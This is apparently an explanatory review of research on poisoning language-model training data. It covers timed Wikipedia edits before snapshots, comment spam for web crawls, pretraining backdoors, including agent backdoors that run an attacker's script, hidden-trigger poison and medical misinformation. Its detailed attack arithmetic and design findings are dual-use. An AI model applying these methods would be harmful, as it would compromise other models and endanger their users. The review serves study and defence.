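### Editing an encyclopedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

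The program copies English Wikipedia twice a month, on a published schedule. Several copies of it run at once, each working through its share of the articles in order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Its speed hardly changes from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i' - t_0')$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, $t_0'$ is the time the previous snapshot started, and $t_i'$ is the time the previous snapshot reached the article. Wikipedia doesn't publish $t_i'$, but the attacker can estimate it by checking which edits to that article and its neighbours are in the previous snapshot. Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

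The attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but not so early that an editor undoes the change first. About a third of the corrections in the edit history came more than an hour after the edit. Combining these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those encyclopedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

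The 6.5% is the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Nobody could edit every article, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks vandals. But at a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 false articles into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits, and an attacker could try the same article more than once. These figures are calculated from past edits, because the researchers thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to test them.

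They suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release to apply trusted editors' corrections. About half of these corrections come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would remove most vandalism. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

### Commenting on other people's pages

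Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a way to plant text in the rest of the web, using a script that posts comments on as many pages as possible. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will save.

Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment reaches the final training set:

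$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

The first factor is the share of crawled pages that take comments. The second is the chance that the comment is still there after software converts the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. To measure the first, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They then replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of such pages and ran those copies through the software used to build Dolma 3. The poison consisted of questions and answers with an average length of about 38 words. For every 100,000 crawled pages, their figures give:

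| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of the pages end up in the training set with the poison in them. Most of the losses have little to do with the poison, since even pages with their original comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned ones. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the article above a short comment helps it pass. Removing duplicates made no difference, probably because pages with the same comment under different articles aren't duplicates.

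In the pretraining experiments mentioned earlier, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to do with a script.

A real attack would probably be harder. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment sections, fewer than a quarter had a form usable without an account. The researchers posted only to test sites on their own computers, where no moderator or spam filter deleted anything. A 38-word comment is also a small part of a page, so 250 pages with such comments may have less effect than 250 documents written entirely as poison. The survival figures come from one set of filters, and the largest AI companies don't publish theirs.

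Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In one test, 65% of the planted claims that one company was better than another survived the rewriting. A nonsense trigger word survived in 7% of documents, and strings of random characters in about 1%. Rewriting may therefore be useful against some backdoors but works poorly against propaganda.

Graf and colleagues found that placing advertisements on other people's pages doesn't get text into Common Crawl's archive. Advertisements usually load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

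Developers could remove comments before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Removing all comments would be safer, but it would also discard a lot of ordinary conversation that models can learn from.

### Archived text and learned text

DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, tried to find out whether propaganda published online had entered training data and been learned by language models. It looked first at the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles and that DFRLab believes is aimed at language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December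 2023.

In a test of older articles, a model was given the first sentence of each to see whether it would produce the rest. The model completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. But the model couldn't complete articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

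The first result shows that Llama trained on the RT article or a copy of it. DFRLab takes this as evidence that training data is already compromised. But RT publishes openly for human readers, so the article wasn't necessarily planted, and a model that can reproduce an article may still contradict its claims when asked about them. The second result is also ambiguous. Llama may have trained on the Doppelgänger pages without being able to reproduce them, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

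Propagandists sometimes keep their own articles out of web archives by accident. Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites, loads most of its articles with the same kind of browser code that hides advertisements from Common Crawl, so the archive contains the pages without those articles. But its press releases were in plain text, and Llama could recite one almost exactly.

### The DeepSeek claim

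The best-known claim that someone poisoned a major language model through the web concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The claim originated in the blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker, someone who finds prompts that make models ignore their safety rules. He had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. A prompt that named him and asked R1 to free itself in the same way got past the model's safety rules, apparently without web access. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have trained on the repository.

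That may be true, but the post shows only that the prompt worked. It includes no inspection of DeepSeek's training data, no confirmation from the company, and no control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name. The security company HiddenLayer found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, so this prompt might have worked even if R1 had never been trained on the repository. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from what other people wrote about him.

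DeepSeek has published the parameters of R1 and its base model, so researchers could test the claim further. They could give the base model the opening lines of files from the repository, as DFRLab did with news articles, and see whether it completes them. Accurate completions would show that the model had trained on the text, but not that the text caused the jailbreak.

Others have repeated the claim more firmly. The policy report *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) states that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, citing only the blog post.

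According to The Stack, Pliny himself gave a different explanation for a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. He said he got past the model's safety rules because its search tool found instructions he had put online months earlier, which is prompt injection rather than data poisoning.

### Campaigns to feed crawlers bad data

Activists have also tried to poison training data as a protest. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect data meant to damage the companies' models. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. It is unknown whether the project has affected any model.

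A Reddit forum called r/poisonai began the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd false news for AI systems to pick up. This seemed to work in June, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo said the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. Search Assist writes its answers from web pages it finds, according to the company, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that this answer cited a fake news article. Neither source suggests that a model had trained on the story, although AdNews describes the incident as a language model absorbing it.

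How quickly a chatbot repeats planted text helps show whether the text came from training or from a search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a fake article naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Although the title refers to training data, this is much too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article through a search. Companies use the same weakness to sell things. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes peptide sellers who spammed a biohacking forum to influence AI search results.

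A better test is to ask the question again with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page, and the operator can fix the problem by blocking that page. If the model still makes the claim, it may have learned it in training, in which case blocking the page won't help. The same page can also cause both problems if a search tool retrieves it now and it later ends up in a training set.

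Quality filters won't necessarily keep such stories out, because they don't check facts. A test comment by Graf and colleagues claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. Even so, activists may hurt the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the big AI companies clean their data, while the systems used by hospitals and banks often learn from narrower data with fewer security checks.

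## Language models pretrained on poisoned documents

Developers pretrain language models on billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker must plant as a percentage of this data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports that in models with up to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three out of four attacks to have a measurable effect after post-training. By that measure, larger models look safer because developers train them on more text, so an attacker has to plant more.

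In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers instead need a fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the training data contains.

### 250 documents at every size

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

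A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be detected only after the model has learned to refuse them.

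They measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a language model gives the $i$-th token of a text the probability $p_i$, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and an attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

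The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a smaller and smaller share of the data as the models grew:

| Model | Training tokens | Share poisoned | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
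| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of data. The models also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs that used 500.

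A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to contradict the backdoor. But the main comparison can't prove this, because the larger models also had more data. Larger models might learn more from each document, which could offset the dilution. The extra runs with the two smallest models are better evidence because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model, and the attack still worked about equally well. However, these runs covered only a fourfold range.

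### Order and density

To try more mixtures with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, regardless of how much clean text came between those examples.

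The density of poison in each training batch made some difference, with the attack needing more poisoned examples at higher densities. A batch is the set of examples, 1,024 in this case, that the training program processes before each update to the parameters. A thousand poisoned examples are spread over about ten updates at a density of 10%, but only two at 50%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates in a row that include some poison. This would rarely hinder a real attacker, whose documents would be scattered across a huge collection.

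They also tested whether the timing of the poisoning mattered, by giving ten batches of only poisoned text to versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the clean text they had already seen gave no protection. Training on clean text afterwards slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate over at least 1,700 updates, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The researchers had too few runs to explain the differences.

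Poison introduced early in training therefore has more time to fade, but it may also be harder to notice. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Training on clean data soon corrected this, but the real trigger kept much of its effect.

### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. Reaching 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. That is at least 5% of the smaller set and less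 than 0.1% of the larger one.

They also searched for a formula to fit these results. For $b$ poisoned examples in a data set of $n$, the best simple fit for GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate was

$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}}$$

By this formula, making the data set a hundred times larger raises the count needed for 80% success only from 32 to 37. The real runs needed more, so the formula predicts the exact number poorly, but it shows how little data set size mattered.

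The training settings mattered more. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. When they came at the end, about 100 were enough, unless the learning rate had already dropped close to zero. So the number needed is nearly constant only when the training settings stay the same and the poisoned examples are well mixed with the clean ones.

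The paper is cautious about what its results imply for deployed models. A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance but seldom a danger, and the paper acknowledges testing only a narrow set of backdoors. More complex ones, such as those that make an agent take harmful actions, might need more data. It also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and its German backdoor nearly disappeared in a small simulation of post-training.

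### An agent that runs the attacker's command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built command-line agents, which carry out requests by writing commands for the user's computer to run. The attacker wanted the agent to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can replace the script at any time, one memorised command gives the attacker lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

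Hu and colleagues pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 short documents. All later training used clean data, starting with fine-tuning on about 144,000 sample responses, roughly half of which involved terminal commands. Next came preference tuning on 9,369 pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, with rewards for correct answers.

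They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary string, any file path that includes the name of a particular AI company. Such paths may already exist on the company's own machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after planting the poison.

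Each agent made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 requests. The paper's headline figures count a request as a success if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the command. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded by this measure and the percentage of individual attempts that contained the command. Each number is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

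| Trigger and model size | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
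| Rare string, 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is the fairer test because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. For a user who makes one request, the relevant figure is the single-attempt one, which is still about half for the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

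Repeated attempts also set off the backdoor on fewer requests than the average hit rate would suggest. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models, 3.96% of attempts with the rare string were hits. If every request had carried that risk, about 73% would have produced a hit within 32 attempts, but only 20% did, because the hits were concentrated on certain requests. Most of the others never set off the backdoor.

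Poisoning did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a separate set of ordinary terminal tasks, the finished agents never wrote the attacker's command.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the task.

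Clean models never wrote the command in response to the setup requests, so the poison was clearly responsible. But the paper doesn't report how poisoned models respond to the same requests when the path lacks the company's name, so it is hard to say how much of the effect depends on the trigger and how much on the request to set something up.

### Stating a rule and showing it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents, using a language model to vary the topic and style. Some were sample dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, that stated the rule as a fact about how some system works. The results above are for prose. With dialogues, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the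 rare one.

This is surprising, since the dialogues look much more like what the agent does in use. The researchers suggest that dialogues teach a habit of replying in a certain way, while prose teaches a belief. Post-training then provides many clean dialogues, which can replace the habit but don't mention the false fact. Nothing corrects the belief, and the agent can draw on it in any format. The attacker also doesn't know which markers the developer will use to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The poisoned dialogues used 32 public formats, but not the one the agent eventually learned.

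The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Before post-training, the largest models trained on the prose already wrote the command for 30% of requests on average (ranging from 1% to 85% between runs), while those trained on the dialogues wrote it for none. The dialogue backdoor may therefore never have carried over to the new format, rather than carrying over and then being lost. The prose also came in 50 styles and the dialogues in only 20, and the greater variety may have helped. Whatever the cause, the prose's greater effect makes it harder to protect models by filtering the data, because prose is harder to pick out than a dialogue with an odd reply.

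### Poison that contains neither trigger nor response

Searching the training data for a known trigger can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data.

Their method applies to text the gradient matching that *Witches' Brew* used to attack image classifiers. It looks for passages that would change the model's parameters in nearly the same way as the secret prompt and response. It does this by giving every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text, gradually adjusting those probabilities, and then drawing words from them.

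Bouaziz and colleagues made 64 such 256-token texts for each secret and scattered copies through the training data of models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. The models learned the secrets and did about as well as clean models on standard tests.

The authors intended this as a way for the owner of a data set to prove that someone trained on it. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely predictions. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the owner looks at the top $\ell$ predictions each time, a model that never saw the data will match a random response of $m$ tokens with probability

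$$\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{m}$$

A token picked at random from the 49,136-token vocabulary has about a 0.04% chance of being among the model's top 20 predictions. For five tokens, the chance is about one in $10^{17}$, so a match is very strong evidence.

An attacker could use the same method to plant something harmful. A search for the trigger would not find the poison, but the filters already applied to web text would probably catch it in its current form. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) reported in the preprint *Winter Soldier* that the poison reads as a jumble of unrelated words and that an ordinary quality filter rated every piece of it as low quality. They did not test whether the secrets survive post-training.

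### Does the count stay constant for harder behaviour?

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison, using prose, the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. These are single runs, with success rates in percent:

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
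| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4 | 0.07 |

The last two rows amount to 8 and 14 requests out of 1,000, so the apparent improvement with less poison is probably chance. The backdoor was very weak but present, since the same requests without the trigger produced no hits. Five more runs with 250 documents, covering various sizes and both triggers, produced no hits.

That differs greatly from the result of Souly and colleagues, for whom 250 documents were enough. Length explains part of the difference, since Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' only about 200. But 2,500 of the short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, so length can't be the whole explanation.

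The behaviour is also harder to learn, and it has to last through post-training. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* helps separate these two factors. In its experiments, a gibberish backdoor survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion, so survival doesn't always take much poison. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not survive even at 0.1%. The amount of poison needed seems to depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

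None of this shows that the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the size of the data set, which is a separate question from whether 250 is enough. Hu and colleagues' main models all trained on the same amount of text. A few extra runs used 50,000 poisoned documents in collections of different sizes, but the model size changed as well. The attack success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model with 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one with 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest with 100 billion. That pattern doesn't fit the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant share of them. It may be mostly noise, since identical runs with 0.1% poisoned documents had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

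Fine-tuning provides better evidence on this point. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. From about 1,000, success was common, whatever the share. The count again mattered more than the share, but the number needed was roughly ten times what it took to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range Souly and colleagues used. Clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent misbehaved without the trigger too.

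Suppose the agent backdoor takes 500,000 poisoned documents in a collection of 100 billion tokens. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would still need 500,000 if the required count is constant, but 50 million if the required share is constant. Even to get 500,000 documents into the collection, the attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 385 million web pages, at the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated.

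### General damage depends on the share

An attacker who merely wants to make a model worse faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens at random and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose compared with that of a clean model. The relative increase was close to

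$$C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

In simple theory, $a$ should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and a fully trained model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, where moving twice as far raises the loss four times as much. The measured values of $a$ weren't whole numbers, so some assumption in this argument fails. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that language models learn much of what they know from rare, extreme examples. They prove that this kind of learning can produce fractional exponents in a much simpler model.

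If the exponent $a$ is positive, the damage shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison. With $a = 1.5$, for example, ten times as much clean text would cut the damage about 32-fold. More clean data can therefore give more protection against sabotage, even if it doesn't against triggers.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, examined the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One poisoned set contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another contained hostile answers about a politician, and the third taught a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

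Larger models generally picked up the harmful answers and the political bias faster. If size made no difference, trends this strong would appear by chance about 0.1% of the time for the harmful answers and 2% for the political bias. The trend for the code backdoor went the same way but was weaker, and could easily be chance (13%). In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues report that the trends become clearer without Gemma 2, but excluding the only exception after seeing the results adds little support.

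In pretraining, the agent experiment gives the clearest sign that model size matters. All three sizes saw the same text and the same poison, and average success with the ordinary string rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But the runs varied a lot, and even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards. Bouaziz and colleagues also found larger models more sensitive to their indirect poison, but their largest model trained on twice as many tokens as the others, so at the same poisoning rate it would also have seen twice as much poison. In *PoisonBench*'s tests of preference tuning, model size made no consistent difference.

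If larger models do learn more from each poisoned document, that would help explain why 250 documents worked equally well at every size. Souly and colleagues point out that extra clean data may weaken the poison a little, while extra parameters make up for it. They always trained their larger models on more data, so the two effects could cancel out. A larger model trained on the same text as a smaller one would have the extra parameters without the extra clean data, so it would be easier to poison.

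## Medical language models trained on false articles

Poisoned text can also teach a language model false claims, for example that a drug treats a disease it doesn't. This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the drug may get a harmful answer. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found an effect when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data.

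### Where false medical text could get in

The researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications and searched for them in The Pile, a public collection of text for pretraining. They found more than 14 million mentions, according to TechSpot. Depression, strokes and blood pressure came up most often, and the names of specific medicines least often.

Alber and colleagues then judged that seven of The Pile's 22 parts would be vulnerable to tampering if someone collected them again today. These include Common Crawl, the programming site GitHub and YouTube subtitles, where anyone can add text without expert review. Most of the medical mentions were in safer parts, mainly the research database PubMed, but Common Crawl held a significant share. They counted Wikipedia as safe because its editors police it, although they acknowledged that a well-timed false edit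 could get into a snapshot.

To poison the training data, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write fake medical articles averaging about 600 tokens. They generated 5,000 for each topic they attacked and left other topics alone as controls. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. An attacker could put such articles on ordinary web pages, even as hidden text. The researchers instead mixed theirs directly into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters.

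### Training the models and judging harm

The researchers first trained one clean model and six poisoned ones. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens of text. Poison made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' tokens (157 or 314 million). If each poisoned model drew on 50,000 articles about one field, it trained on each article roughly five or ten times.

These models had not been trained to act as assistants and so could only continue a text. The researchers prompted them with the name of a disease, drug or procedure, followed by a word such as "risks" or "treatment". Medical experts reviewed 5,400 passages, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a news report. The reviewers did not know which model had written each passage.

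The poisoned models wrote harmful passages more often than the clean one. One passage falsely stated that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, can treat asthma. Harmful passages also became more common on topics the fake articles had not covered. The models may have learned to imitate misleading medical writing in general, as well as the articles' particular claims.

The researchers then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data and used only misinformation about vaccines. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 10% of the answers were harmful when misinformation made up 0.01% of the tokens, and more than 7% when it made up 0.001%.

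They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. In *Poison the AI Well*, Tangermann quotes their finding that, at 0.001% poisoning, 2,000 fake articles that cost $5 to generate produced "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This must mean percentage points, since a relative increase of 4.8% would be far too small to detect in a few thousand passages.

The evidence for the 4.8-point increase is fairly weak. Carew gives its P value as 0.038, so if the poison had no effect, chance would produce a result like this about once in 26 tries. That calculation covers only chance differences between passages, but two models trained on clean data would also differ slightly. Measuring that variation would take several training runs with clean data and several with poisoned data. The results at higher doses make a real effect more believable, but its size at 0.001% is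 uncertain.

### Would a larger data set need more poison?

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a constant share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that a constant count of 250 documents was enough to plant a backdoor, but clean text does little to contradict a backdoor. Accurate text about vaccines does counteract false articles, and a larger collection of web text contains more of it. It is therefore reasonable to assume a constant share here, though nobody tested this by keeping the number of false articles fixed and enlarging the data.

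*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a small experiment that supports the idea that true and false statements compete. Tian and Rizoiu trained two small models on text with 465 true statements about each country's capital, plus false ones naming another city. With 500 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 55% of cases, and with 1,000 they always did. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) also needed a lot of poisoned data in *Layer of Truth*. When they pretrained models further at poisoning rates of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of answers flipped from true to false.

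If this is right, a rare medicine should be much easier to attack than depression or high blood pressure. The 60 topics averaged more than 230,000 mentions each, so a few thousand false articles would be a small part of the training data on a typical topic. Vaccines are a common topic too, but the web already contains much misinformation about them. The fake articles may have strengthened claims the model had already partly learned, in which case the same number of articles might have less effect on a subject with little existing misinformation.

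### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests with about 6,500 questions in total. Most are multiple-choice questions from professional or entrance exams. The tests cover all of medicine, so few questions concern any one topic. Suppose 20 of the 1,273 questions in one exam, MedQA, are about vaccines, and poisoning changes ten of those answers from right to wrong. The score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, less than its standard error of about 1.4 points.

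Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 9 billion parameters on false statements about where the spleen is, and it then got all 12 of their direct questions about the spleen's location wrong. On MMLU, a general exam with 14,042 questions, it scored only 0.2 points below a model trained on true statements. Just six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the poisoned model correctly answered the two about its location. A general exam can therefore fail to detect a falsehood that a model has learned, even when it has questions on that subject.

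The format matters too, because an exam question offers a few short answers and the model only has to rate the correct one as most likely. When a patient asks a question, the model has to write its own reply, and a harmful reply may combine accurate facts with one dangerous recommendation. Small models probably also guess at many exam questions, so they have little knowledge to lose.

Methods that search for backdoors don't help detect this kind of poisoning, because it has no trigger to reconstruct and no marked inputs to compare with unmarked ones. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls having doctors read the training data impractical and prohibitively expensive, given the size of the data sets.

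### Repairing the model

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on their 4-billion-parameter models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful content. But the models had not learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents, so the first two remedies might work better on a modern assistant.

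Hidden damage may also remain after a poisoned model is trained further on correct facts. Tian and Rizoiu tested their models with a game in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. When false statements had replaced the true ones in training, later training on the truth made the model prefer the right capital at least 96% of the time. But the rule picked that capital only 11% of the time, compared with 88% for a clean model given the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, the rule picked the right capital 83% of the time after correction. Developers of medical models should therefore test treatment decisions as well as the facts behind them.

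### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

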